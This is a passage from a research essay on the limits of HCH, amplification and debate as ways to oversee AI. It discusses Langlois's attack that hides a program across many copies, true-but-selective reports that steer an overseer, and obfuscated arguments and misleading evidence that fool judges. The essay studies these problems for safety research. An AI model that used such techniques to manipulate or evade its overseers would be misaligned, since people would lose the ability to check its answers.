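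Dai doubted that the copies could use those hunches. Suppose they are looking for a string of ones and zeros that passes some test, and the network has learned that the first digit almost always follows from a simple property of the problem. When the copies move on to a longer string, they divide the work by asking for solutions that begin with 0 and for solutions that begin with 1. Each question already fixes the first digit, so the hunch helps with neither. Saunders proposed that they ask how likely each opening is to lead to a solution, then search the more promising one first. He thought a few general questions like this might capture enough of what the network has learned, but he wasn't sure they would solve the whole problem. The example is also favourable because a program can test a string, whereas the copies have no comparable test for whether they have caught the tone of a French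 sentence.

### Down to a single pixel

Saunders quotes Christiano's most concrete evidence that small pieces can be enough, which comes from a game he played about images. Two debaters who can see a picture try to convince a judge, who can't, of what it shows. One might say it is a cat because it has pointed ears. If the other disagrees, they move to a smaller claim, such as that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about one pixel, which the judge may then look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that amplification could classify images by working through the same claims in reverse, from the pixels up to the cat.

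Dai answered with photographs of two people who look alike. Someone who knows both people can tell the photographs apart at a glance but may not know what the difference is, and so would have no smaller claim to make. Another person who tried the game noticed that the debaters argued mostly by drawing boxes around the ears or eyes, and that the single pixel mattered much less.

The game also leaves out part of the tree's task. Both debaters can see the whole picture, so they know which claims are worth making, and a debate follows only one chain of claims down to one pixel. In a low-bandwidth tree, no copy sees the whole picture, so the copies would have to ask about small patches and combine the answers to discover that there are two lines somewhere and that these belong to an ear.

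OpenAI tried a version for computers, in which the judge is a program that sees only a few pixels and the debaters take turns choosing which ones. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* repeats the experiment with better controls. It divides each picture into 36 cells and shows the judge four of them. With four random cells, the judge identified 60.6 per cent of handwritten digits. When a helper who could see the whole image chose the four cells that best supported the right answer, accuracy rose to 99.2 per cent, the same as for a program that saw the whole image. On small colour photographs, it rose from 39.3 to 70.2 per cent, compared with 70.9 for the whole image. A small part of an image can therefore be enough if someone who has seen all of it chooses the part.

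In another condition, the helper could argue for any answer and tried only to make the judge agree. The more cells it could search through, the more often it found four that supported a wrong answer. Across six sets of images, the accuracy of the answers it chose fell by between 3.1 and 22.8 per cent. Most of this decline was prevented by letting an opponent choose some of the cells, or by training the judge on cells that such a helper had chosen. The trained judge identified 95.8 per cent of the digits even without an opponent. A program that classifies digits is a very rough model of Hugh, but these results suggest that a small view is not safe in itself. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36, which was enough for the helper to find misleading ones. Training the judge on misleading views corresponds to Christiano's proposal to search for attacks and train Hugh to resist them.

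Some of the theory behind debate may not hold for very small messages either. A commenter on *AI safety via debate* pointed out that its main theorem lets the debaters' statements grow with the length of the question, whereas security might require a fixed limit. This is less of a problem for HCH, because Hubinger's copies can carry out any computation with one symbol and two pointers each.

### An attack that no copy sees

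That same ability is the basis of Eric Langlois's objection, which won $3,000 in *Prize for probable problems*. He observes that meta-execution can also imitate any computer program. If a particular tree can do this in practice, someone might write an input that makes it run a program of their choosing. The attacker would then control the answer at the top of the tree, even though no copy had read anything harmful.

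Langlois says a tree needn't allow this just because its designers used meta-execution. But he thinks it would be difficult to prevent in any tree useful enough to answer general questions, because systems often turn out to be able to run any program even when nobody designed them to. One of his examples is return-oriented programming, a way of breaking into computers. The attacker can't add code but can control the order in which the machine runs fragments of its existing code, and with enough fragments that is often sufficient to run any program. The copies' standard responses to short messages could serve as the fragments.

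For instance, an attacker could hide a set of instructions in a long document about transit. One copy looks up a symbol, another applies a rule to it, and a third passes the result along, all following the manual correctly. A Hugh who read the whole document might wonder why a transit report contained a table of symbols, but each copy sees only one line. Saunders added that although small pieces protect each copy, they make it harder for the tree to detect that something is wrong.

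Langlois has not shown that such an input exists for any real tree. Christiano said the objection was a reason to expect security amplification to be harder than it looks. The objection still weakens the inference that a group of safe copies is itself safe, which Christiano already doubted because harmful patterns might spread from copy to copy.

### Looking for a size that works

In the discussion with Dai, Saunders said that copies who see a lot might be competent but become untrustworthy, while copies who see very little might stay trustworthy but not be competent. He did not know whether some amount in between would leave them competent and trustworthy enough.

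How small a piece can be depends on the task. "Would the new line change where people live?" has eight words, so a limit of ten words would not have stopped Hugh from asking the question he missed. An ordinary sentence for translation might have 20 words, which falls between Saunders's two figures, so the translator's skill might survive if attacks are rare enough. The conversation about gardening, in which people had to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously, would be far over the limit. A recognisable face would also be far over it, since 24 pixels make a picture only six pixels wide and four high.

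An experiment could look for a workable size by giving people a task that depends on tacit skill, such as translation, and steadily reducing how much each person may see. At each size, one group would measure the quality of the results and whether it improved as more people took part. Continued improvement would be evidence of universality, but it would count against universality if quality levelled off. A second group would search for attacks at each size. The scheme would look promising for that task if, at some size, the results were good and the second group found no attacks.

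Christiano hoped to have evidence of this kind before anyone builds very powerful AI. He wanted a clearer account of corrigibility, a candidate core that people could test, and worked examples of complex tasks broken into simple pieces. He also saw a significant risk that he would become very pessimistic about the strict version of his approach. A looser version might still work, but he thought it would be hard to tell in advance. Dai suspected that the abilities he worried about would appear only after so much amplification that a project like Ought's could not show them.

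Even if no piece size works, Saunders sees some use for large pieces. A high-bandwidth tree could do limited tasks for a limited time while people look for something better. Researchers might also find ways to make the final trained model robust even if the person it learned from is open to attack.

People can also check only a limited number of questions for attacks. Ten thousand people working for a year, at the best rate Christiano thought likely, would cover the equivalent of about two trillion random questions. That is 41 bits, or roughly 16 words of ordinary English. If Hugh can do a task well when each copy sees 16 words, people could test whether pieces of that size are safe. If he needs a page, they would have to rely on automated searches or on a theoretical argument that nobody has yet produced.

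## Judging answers the person cannot check

Whatever size the pieces are, each copy must decide what to do with answers from lower in the tree about matters it has not examined. In cousin_it's ten-level tree, the Hugh at the top has a day to decide whether to believe ten replies. Each reply draws on the work of 111,111,111 copies, about 300,000 person-years in total.

This is harmless when an answer is easier to check than to find. If the copies spend years looking for the factors of a large number, Hugh only has to multiply together the ones they send him. But he has no similar way to check a forecast of how many people will ride a new line in 15 years. He can accept it, reject it, or ask other copies what is wrong with it, but then he has to judge their reports too.

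### Steering with true statements

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* that a person in this position may not really be making the decision. He compares the person to a king with all-seeing ministers. The king can't handle a question of immense importance alone, so he has the ministers summarise the facts and predict the results of each policy. Armstrong thinks they could push him into any decision by choosing their words. The king would have no defence if they agreed to lie, but Armstrong worries more about ministers who tell only the truth.

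Suppose a city has 500,000 commuters and a new line would slow the journeys of a tenth of them. One copy reports that nine in ten commuters would travel at least as fast as they do now. Another reports that 50,000 people would lose time every working day. Both reports are true, but Hugh might approve the line after reading the first and ask for a different route after reading the second.

Hugh could ask for a fair summary, but Armstrong doubts that anyone can define one. People's preferences are partly unformed and contradict each other, so every way of presenting a choice may change what the reader wants. If so, there is no neutral summary to compare a slanted one against. Ministers who all have the same bias and can influence the king will all push him the same way, even if they don't collude.

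If Hugh is honest, faithful copies of him won't agree to lie to him. They do share his biases, so if he tends to think in averages, he may get ten reports about the average commuter. Because the bias is his own, the reports don't push him towards somebody else's goals. The greater danger is that all ten leave out something he would have cared about.

Armstrong also describes how manipulation could develop without anyone intending it. If a person asks several assistants for a plan and stops at the first one they like, distillation trains the next model to produce plans that this person quickly accepts. Armstrong expects that after a few more rounds the models would be extremely good at manipulating the person. Screening out assistants that seem corrupt would favour those that merely look innocent. Similar selection can happen in a tree with no training if Hugh asks 20 copies for a plan and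 keeps the one that reads best.

One commenter replied that Cotra's article, Armstrong's main source for the method, had left out corrigibility. An assistant with slightly wrong values has a motive to manipulate the person, whereas one that is trying to keep the person in control would have to be more badly flawed before it did so. The commenter admitted that this advantage might not be real, and that it depends on the original person being corrigible. Armstrong said he had repeatedly failed to make a strong form of corrigibility work, and that it did not resolve contradictory preferences. Corrigibility addresses the motive to manipulate, but a copy that sincerely wants to keep Hugh informed still has to decide what to put in a short report, and it can mention the 50,000 slower journeys only if it thinks of them.

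Another commenter, who was working with Ought, pointed out that the tree divides its work into tasks that people can understand. Researchers could therefore inspect it, trace how a mistake arose, and test the morally difficult questions especially thoroughly. That would be an advantage over a single model whose reasoning nobody can read, but only if people who look at one task at a time can tell good reasoning from bad.

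### One step of an argument at a time

Ought (2020) tested this with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. Either way, the expert built an argument for the claim out of subclaims and short quotations. A second expert chose quotations that counted against each step. Judges who had not read the review saw one step in isolation and estimated how likely it was to hold. An argument passed only if all its steps passed.

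Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims. When judges saw only the claim, they did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the best scoring rule accepted ten of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. This strict rule rejected an argument if any judge put any step below about 23 per cent.

However, Ought chose this rule after seeing the results, and the judges disagreed so much that the choice greatly affected accuracy. Accuracy fell from 69 to 59 per cent under a rule that passed a step when roughly three-quarters of its judges thought it more likely than not. Ought examined nine false claims that passed under this second rule, and in eight, the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing.

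One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. The judges wrongly accepted the argument. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history. The second expert could object only by quoting the review, and a quotation can't show that something is missing from the review. Ought suggested also allowing written explanations, but had not yet tried it.

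These arguments had at most a handful of steps and were about texts a judge could have read in a few minutes. The trial shows that judging steps separately can expose some bad arguments, but people still missed the kind of gap that spoiled Hugh's transit plan, even with the relevant step in front of them.

### One false step in a long argument

In Ought's trial, an expert who had read the review could say what was wrong with a false claim. Hugh is worse off when the experts can't find the mistake either. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in their 2020 report *Debate update*. A long argument reaches a false conclusion because of one or two bad steps. Its author and an honest expert both know the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the mistakes are.

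For example, suppose a copy tells Hugh that 8,051 is prime because none of the 24 primes up to 89 divides it. (Checking primes up to the square root, which is just under 90, is enough.) But 8,051 is 83 × 97, so the step for 83 is false and the other 23 are true. An expert can discover that the conclusion is wrong without finding the false step. If 8,051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by it would leave a remainder of 1. A quick calculation shows that it doesn't, but does not reveal that 83 is a factor.

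If Hugh checks one of the 24 steps at random, he has a 23 in 24 chance of picking a true one, which would look the same if the whole argument were sound. He can check all 24 steps, but Barnes and Christiano's own example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that experts can show is not prime although they cannot find its factors. An argument that goes through the possible factors of such a number has far too many steps for any tree to check.

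Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in a real debate, because an expert could explain why the false step would be so hard to find. They give a more general construction that works for any false claim X. The arguer picks a statement B that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

- B implies X.
- If B implies X, then X is true.

The assertions "B implies X" and "B" together prove X. In formal logic, "B implies X" is false only when B is true and X is false. Since X is false, the first assertion is false if B is true and the second is false if B is false, so exactly one is wrong. Nobody can tell which without knowing whether B is true. The arguer can then defend each assertion in the same way, using a new statement in place of B. A true assertion splits into two true ones, while a false assertion splits into one true and one false.

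After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and exactly one is false. Someone who checks 100 of them has about a 10 per cent chance of finding it. A judge who considers each assertion 99.9 per cent likely to be true has assigned the right probabilities, but the proof's conclusion is still false.

### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano came across the problem while running debates between people about physics questions, such as one about an iceberg and another about a ball on a string. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, in front of a judge who knew less physics. To qualify, judges had to answer five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

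The researchers had already stopped several simpler tricks. To keep debaters from being evasive, they made each side state separate claims and had the debaters argue about one claim at a time. To keep debaters from changing what their words meant, they let a debater question a member of the opposing team who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. If that member understood a word differently from their teammate, the inconsistency would show.

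Dishonest debaters could still win by building a long argument. They chose a subclaim that was probably true if their answer was right, about 50 per cent likely to be true if their answer was wrong, and similar to what an honest debater might say. They then defended it with another subclaim chosen the same way. After many rounds, they were either defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to support their answer.

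As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had studied. They don't report how often such an argument fooled a judge, and Barnes said they had not systematically tried the arguments on other experts. So the trials show that skilled people can construct such arguments in ordinary language, but not how well the arguments work.

Honest arguments did not look much better. In two examples, less than half of the argument took about 30 steps, and judges often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single step to favour the honest side. Experts often recognise an answer through concepts that took them years to learn, and an argument that avoids those concepts can be extremely long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about AI systems, whose reasoning may be short in the form they use but too long to write out in a form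 people can judge.

Although nobody in HCH is trying to deceive Hugh, a hopeful copy could accidentally use the dishonest debaters' method, looking for plausible subclaims that would support its theory and passing them on for others to confirm. A big enough tree could check every step if each step was simple enough for one copy. A tree with a billion copies at the bottom could handle 29 rounds of the doubling construction but not 30. A trained system has a harder problem, because people examine only a small part of the tree it imitates. Barnes explained that a tree with a bad split and a wrong answer can look just like a good tree until someone unpacks all of it.

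### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the honest side does not need to find the false step. One AI, the prover, answers a question and defends its answer. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is yes.
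2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points. If they point the other way, it loses points.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two of them repeat the process with it.
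5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from that judgement.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and later rounds count more than earlier ones. The prover also gains a small amount at the start if its answer fits the estimator's first probability.

In the example of 8,051, the estimator knows that one of the 24 steps is false but not which one, so it gives each step a probability of 23/24. The prover picks a step and says that this is too low. If the step is true, the prover gains 1/24. If it is false, the prover loses 23/24. A prover that doesn't know where the false step is will gain, on average,

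(23/24 × 1/24) − (1/24 × 23/24) = 0.

To profit, it would have to tell true steps from false ones better than the estimator can. In an obfuscated argument, it can't.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. First, an honest prover that knows the answers to all its subclaims, and has what they call a stable argument, can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against any estimator. Here d is the depth of the debate, and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Second, for any prover there is an estimator, with not much more computing power, that holds the prover's average earnings to

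p/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where p is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small allowance that shrinks if the estimator does more work. A prover that wants to earn as much as possible therefore has to answer nearly all its questions correctly. The second result holds even when the arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

An argument is ρ-stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε probability of being wrong.

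Suppose a copy reports that most of 12 studies found that new transit lines attracted housing, because eight of them did. If two of the eight are mistaken, there is no longer a majority. In the worst case, the eight studies form four pairs, and one pair, equally likely to be any of the four, is always wrong. Each study then has only a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. If the argument were a proof that needed all 12 of its steps, a 1 in 12 chance of error in each step could guarantee failure, and ρ would be 12.

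The number of debates needed to distinguish honest from dishonest provers in training grows roughly as ρᵈ. Five rounds require about 1,000 debates for the argument from studies and about 250,000 for the proof, which is no better than an ordinary debate with subclaims chosen at random. The protocol therefore helps with conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, but not with long chains of reasoning in which every link matters.

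In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account of an earlier version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that a stable argument exists whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence, but that a person may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. For example, if all 12 studies used the same faulty census, counting them would give Hugh false confidence.

In the discussion there, Barnes praised the theory but said the protocol does not solve the original examples. Anyone can be safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the hard part was also accepting long honest arguments, many of which are not stable. Irving agreed that the work should not much change people's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that split questions up. This seems right, and it matters for HCH because proofs and engineering designs often depend on every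 step.

The theorem also assumes more than a real project would have. The proof constructs a good estimator by repeatedly correcting it against the true answers, which nobody has for hard questions, so it shows that such an estimator exists but not how to train one. The bound on the estimator's effort grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per round. Irving said that the prover and estimator must have similar knowledge, or the prover could hide a flaw. He also agreed that a systematic bias in human judgement could break the scheme, which brings back Armstrong's worry about the king. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected an error in how the first version of the proof defined stability.

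Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train a prover and an estimator to debate reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Both started as copies of a one-billion-parameter model, and larger models stood in for the human judge. They report that the two learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. They blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what this kind of training can learn, and say that the small scale is not the whole explanation. But a model that sometimes failed to give a valid probability is a poor test of the idea. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts, whereas the theory requires it to compete with the prover.

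### Answering what one knows and accepting the rest

If Hugh can't judge a reply, he may simply believe it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspect that this kind of trust explains a well-known success from 2022, in which people with access to a language model answered factual questions better than people alone or the model alone. They reanalysed 399 of the conversations. People who got the answer right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong, and accuracy was highest among people who sent none. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that questioning the model was useless. But it is consistent with people answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest.

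That strategy can look like good supervision even though the person corrects mistakes only on questions they could have answered alone. Suppose the person knows 30 per cent of the answers, and the model gets 75 per cent right whether or not the person knows them. Together they score 30 + 0.75 × 70 = 82.5 per cent, which is higher than either would score alone, but the person has corrected only 30 per cent of the model's mistakes. On harder questions, where the person knows 2 per cent of the answers, they would correct only 2 per cent of the mistakes.

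In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first gave their own estimate, then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate. Half also received a list of research suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answer.

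GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions. Participants with the suggestions scored 73 per cent and those without scored 74, so both groups would have done slightly better by copying all of GPT-4's answers. On average, researching the questions made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller in those cases. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and had taken this as support for it. The suggestions brought no overall improvement, probably in part because many were not very useful. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39 per cent of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

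An earlier trial with 192 people and GPT-3.5 had a similar result. The model alone scored 75 per cent, and people who talked to it freely scored 69. People who also read a short argument for each side scored 73 per cent, which was not significantly different from the model. Recchia and colleagues note that they tested only simple kinds of help, on people without expertise, so we can infer little about a full debate from the results. The results do show that 20 minutes of honest effort may not be enough to find a mistake in an unfamiliar field.

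### When deference sets in

None of these experiments varied the gap in ability between the person and the assistant in small steps, so they don't locate a threshold. A review of 106 experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, suggests that the change comes when the assistant becomes better than the person. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In the main experiment of Recchia and colleagues, participants' initial estimates averaged the equivalent of about 54 per cent for the right answer. The assistant was right 75 per cent of the time, and participants' own judgement added nothing to their overall score.

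Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should defer on any question where the assistant is more likely to be right than they are. If the assistant is right 75 per cent of the time, they should overrule it only when they are more than 75 per cent sure it is wrong. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, they need to be more than 99 per cent sure. It then makes sense to defer on almost every question, but the person will miss nearly all the mistakes that remain.

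Hugh is as clever as his copies, but he has less time. Even a copy one level above the bottom of the tree receives ten replies, each the result of another copy's full day of work. If its own day has eight hours, it can spend at most 48 minutes on each reply, with no time left to combine them. It knows the same subjects as the copies who wrote the replies, which should make it a better judge than a freelancer reading about surgery. But if a reply takes more than 48 minutes to check, the copy will have to take it partly on trust.

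## Mistakes that add up and mistakes every copy shares

A copy that doesn't fully check the replies it receives passes their mistakes up the tree along with its own. Hugh rarely makes a mistake on any one question, but a large tree gives him millions of chances to make one. Asking several copies the same question and taking the most common answer removes some of these mistakes, but not the ones that every copy makes.

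### A thousand pieces that must all be right

Suppose a task has 1,000 pieces, the final answer is wrong if any piece is wrong, and Hugh gets each piece right 99 per cent of the time. If his mistakes are independent, meaning that one mistake makes another no more or less likely, the chance of getting all 1,000 right is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 0.004 per cent.

The obvious remedy is to give each piece to five copies and take the majority answer. That answer can be wrong only if at least three of the five make a mistake. There are ten ways to choose three copies from five, so the chance is about 10 × 0.01³, or one in 100,000. A task of 1,000 pieces therefore succeeds about 99 per cent of the time.

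Now suppose that every copy gives the same wrong answer to 0.1 per cent of questions. All the copies will vote for that answer, whether there are five or 5,000. The chance that a task with 1,000 questions contains none of these questions is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With five voters the task succeeds slightly less often than that, and adding more voters can raise the success rate by less than half a percentage point.

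This calculation works for long proofs and engineering designs. It is too pessimistic for conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, and for mistakes so odd that a copy notices them.

### The same person makes the same mistake

A score of 99 per cent on a test doesn't show which kind of mistake Hugh makes. He might have a 1 per cent chance of a slip on every question, or he might get the same 1 per cent of questions wrong every time. Taking five votes on each piece would raise his success rate on the 1,000-piece task to 99 per cent in the first case but leave it at 0.004 per cent in the second. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to ask the same question repeatedly. That is difficult with a real person, who remembers his last answer, but easy with a simulation that starts afresh each time.

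Mistakes every copy shares are more likely to survive a vote when the simulation is faithful, because it reproduces Hugh's misconceptions along with his skills. If the simulation is also deterministic, five copies given the same page will return the same answer, and voting achieves nothing. If it reproduces some of Hugh's natural variation, voting can correct a digit he miscopies one time in a hundred, but not a false belief he holds every time, such as that new transit lines don't change where people live.

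Voting even makes errors more likely on some questions. If each copy has a 60 per cent chance of giving a particular wrong answer, a majority vote among five copies gives that answer 68 per cent of the time, and a vote among 101 gives it about 98 per cent. Voting cannot reduce the share of questions on which one wrong answer is more popular than the right one.

Using different people would help, but people share mistakes too. In Ought's trial with film reviews, several judges often overlooked the same missing evidence.

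### Reliability amplification

Christiano recognised in 2016 that amplification by itself makes a system less reliable. If ten copies each have a 1 per cent chance of failing and any one failure is enough to spoil the result, the group fails nearly 10 per cent of the time. If each round multiplies the failure rate by ten, five rounds raise it from one in a million to one in ten.

He proposed to follow each round with a step he called reliability amplification, which combines several copies into a group that fails less often than any of them. He was thinking mainly of copies that turn against the project. In his example, he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn one day in every million, and he hopes to build a group that fails this way only one day in a billion.

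In the simplest version, three copies talk for a while and each proposes an action. They then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the system picks at random among those with the most approval. Let ε be the chance that one copy is bad. When ε is small, the chance that exactly one of the three is bad is about 3ε, and the chance that two or more are bad is about 3ε². If the system picked one of the three proposals at random, it would choose a single bad copy's proposal a third of the time, so the failure rate would still be ε. The scheme therefore gains nothing unless the good copies can recognise a bad proposal more often than chance. If they always can, the failure rate drops to about 3ε², so one failure in 100 becomes about three in 10,000.

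The copies also have to agree on an answer. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks an answer at random. If copies with different good answers can't agree, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the others, and the failure rate stays at 1 per cent. Five careful copies could write five reasonable transit plans, and each plan would get one vote. On a long job, the copies need a shared plan that any of them can continue, because the copy whose idea they followed may fail later.

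Christiano's scheme also needs copies of roughly equal ability, since a much cleverer bad copy could win the discussion. Exact copies of Hugh meet this condition. But criticising each other's proposals leaves them less time for their own proposals, and a copy with ten replies to read in a day has little time to spare.

Whether reliability improves overall depends on each copy's initial failure rate. Suppose that working in groups of ten multiplies the failure rate by about ten, and that voting then reduces it to three times its square. An initial rate of 0.1 per cent rises to 1 per cent and then falls to 0.03 per cent, so the group is more reliable than a single copy. An initial rate of 1 per cent rises to almost 10 per cent and then falls only to nearly 3 per cent, so the group is less reliable. Christiano considered it plausible, though not certain, that some combination of the two steps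 would improve both ability and reliability. If not, he thought cascading failures could make the idea of building a powerful agent out of weak ones unworkable.

One reader objected that the scheme assumes a small chance of failure on every input. If a copy nearly always fails on some inputs, voting makes failure on those inputs more likely. Christiano's separate plan for attacks is to make the pieces too small to contain one. Neither plan was designed for a non-adversarial question that every copy answers wrongly.

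### Machines made of unreliable parts

Engineers faced the same problem when they built computers from parts that sometimes failed. John von Neumann (1952) gave the first systematic treatment in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956. He began with a memory unit that has a small chance of switching to the opposite state in each cycle. If that chance is 1 per cent, the unit is right only 57 per cent of the time after 100 cycles. After many more cycles, its contents are no more reliable than a coin toss.

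To correct such errors, he used a part that receives three yes-or-no signals and passes on the majority. The part itself malfunctions with probability ε. If each incoming signal is wrong with probability at most η, the output may be wrong with a probability as high as ε + 3η, so errors can grow at every level of the machine. The limit is much lower if the three signals should all carry the same message and their errors are independent:

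ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

When ε is below one in six, repeated votes bring the error rate to a stable level slightly above ε. With ε at 1 per cent, the error rate settles at about 1.03 per cent. When ε is one in six or more, the output drifts towards a coin toss however accurate the first signals were. That threshold applies to an idealised arrangement, and von Neumann proved a stricter limit of 0.73 per cent for a complete construction that works for any circuit.

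Later researchers found exact limits. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, studied circuits called formulas, in which each part sends its output to only one other part. The connections form a tree, as they do in HCH. For parts with an odd number of inputs, k, they proved that formulas can reliably compute every yes-or-no function if and only if ε is below

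1/2 − 2ᵏ⁻² / (k × C),

where C is the number of ways to choose (k − 1)/2 things from k − 1. Three inputs give the limit of one in six, which Hajek and Weller had already proved in 1991, and five inputs give about 23 per cent. For a common kind of part with two inputs, Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found a limit of about 8.9 per cent. "Reliable" has a weak meaning here. The output must be right more often than wrong, by a margin that does not shrink as the function gets harder.

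Under these limits, a tree of any size could in principle correct Hugh's mistakes if they were only random slips on fewer than one in six yes-or-no questions. The corrections could require many extra workers, though. Von Neumann's first construction repeats everything below a vote three times, so a circuit ten levels deep needs about 3¹⁰, or 59,049, parts, and he called it impractical. His second construction sends each message along a large bundle of wires and treats it as a yes if nearly all of them carry a signal. *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays* (Gacs, 1989) says this construction replaces N reliable parts with a number of unreliable ones that grows only as N log N. Going from 1,000 pieces to a million would then roughly double the number of workers needed per piece.

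The bundle also removes the reliance on a single final step. In the first construction, the machine can't be more reliable than its last part, just as a tree can't be more reliable than the Hugh who writes the final answer. The figure of 99 per cent for five voters left out this limit, since it holds only if nobody miscounts the votes. With a bundle, many top-level Hughs would each write an answer and the user would take the majority answer.

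All of this depends on every part failing independently of the others, which Evans and Schulman assume. Von Neumann had to shuffle the wires in the bundle between votes because wires split from the same source would carry the same error. Shuffling is enough for machine parts whose faults are unrelated, but it doesn't help when every wire comes from a Hugh with the same misconception.

### A million moves without a mistake

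*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied these ideas to language models. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models working on their own could usually solve the puzzle with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

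The system used separate calls to GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model, for each move. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded replies that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because they tended to come from confused reasoning. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

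If p is the chance that one call is right, k is the required lead and s is the number of steps, Meyerson and colleagues calculate the chance of a perfect run as

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

A model that was right 99 per cent of the time would finish the puzzle perfectly in about 34 per cent of runs with a lead of three votes, and in about 99 per cent with a lead of four. The small model made roughly one mistake in 1,000 short replies, so a lead of three was enough. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For the 99 per cent model, each extra vote of lead allows about 99 times as many steps.

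The formula assumes that errors are independent, and Meyerson and colleagues looked for shared ones. They first ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves and found none that it got wrong both times. This was a weak test, because a shared-error rate of one in 10,000 could easily have given the same result, yet it would have affected about 100 moves in the full puzzle. During the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would explain. Discarding suspicious replies left fewer such moves, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting. A few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason.

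Even so, the right answer won every vote. If a wrong answer had been more popular on even one move, the run would probably have failed. Shared errors therefore probably affect at most a few questions in a million for this model and this kind of move. This supports the case for very large trees and makes my figure of 0.1 per cent look pessimistic for simple work.

But this task was unusually favourable. The researchers put a known strategy in every prompt and decided in advance what counted as a step. Each step has one right move, so it is easy to tell whether two votes agree. The next worker needs to know only the position of the disks, so notes don't accumulate. The researchers also knew the correct moves, which let them measure the error rate before choosing how many votes to require. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can think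 of one. If copies of Hugh voted on which questions to ask about a transit system, the most popular list would probably leave out housing.

Voting also works best when the task is split into tiny pieces. Two workers who each make 1,000 moves agree only if all 1,000 match. With an error rate of 1 per cent per move, by the paper's formulas, giving each worker 1,000 moves would cost over 10,000 times as much as giving each worker one. Hugh would have to divide the work just as finely to benefit fully from voting, and he loses some of his skills when he sees such small pieces.

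In an early extension, models also proposed ways to split a multiplication of large numbers and voted on the proposals. Meyerson and colleagues call the results promising, but multiplication is another task that people know how to split. The researchers leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide this way, or for which finding the division would take too much computation.

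### Asking a different question

Asking a person the same question again can average out random mistakes, but it doesn't help when every copy gives the same wrong answer. Geoffrey Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, discusses how a tree-shaped computation that consults a person at the bottom might work around such shared mistakes. If the person consistently underestimates how many people will use a new transit line, the computation has to ask something else, such as what happened to passenger numbers in similar cities.

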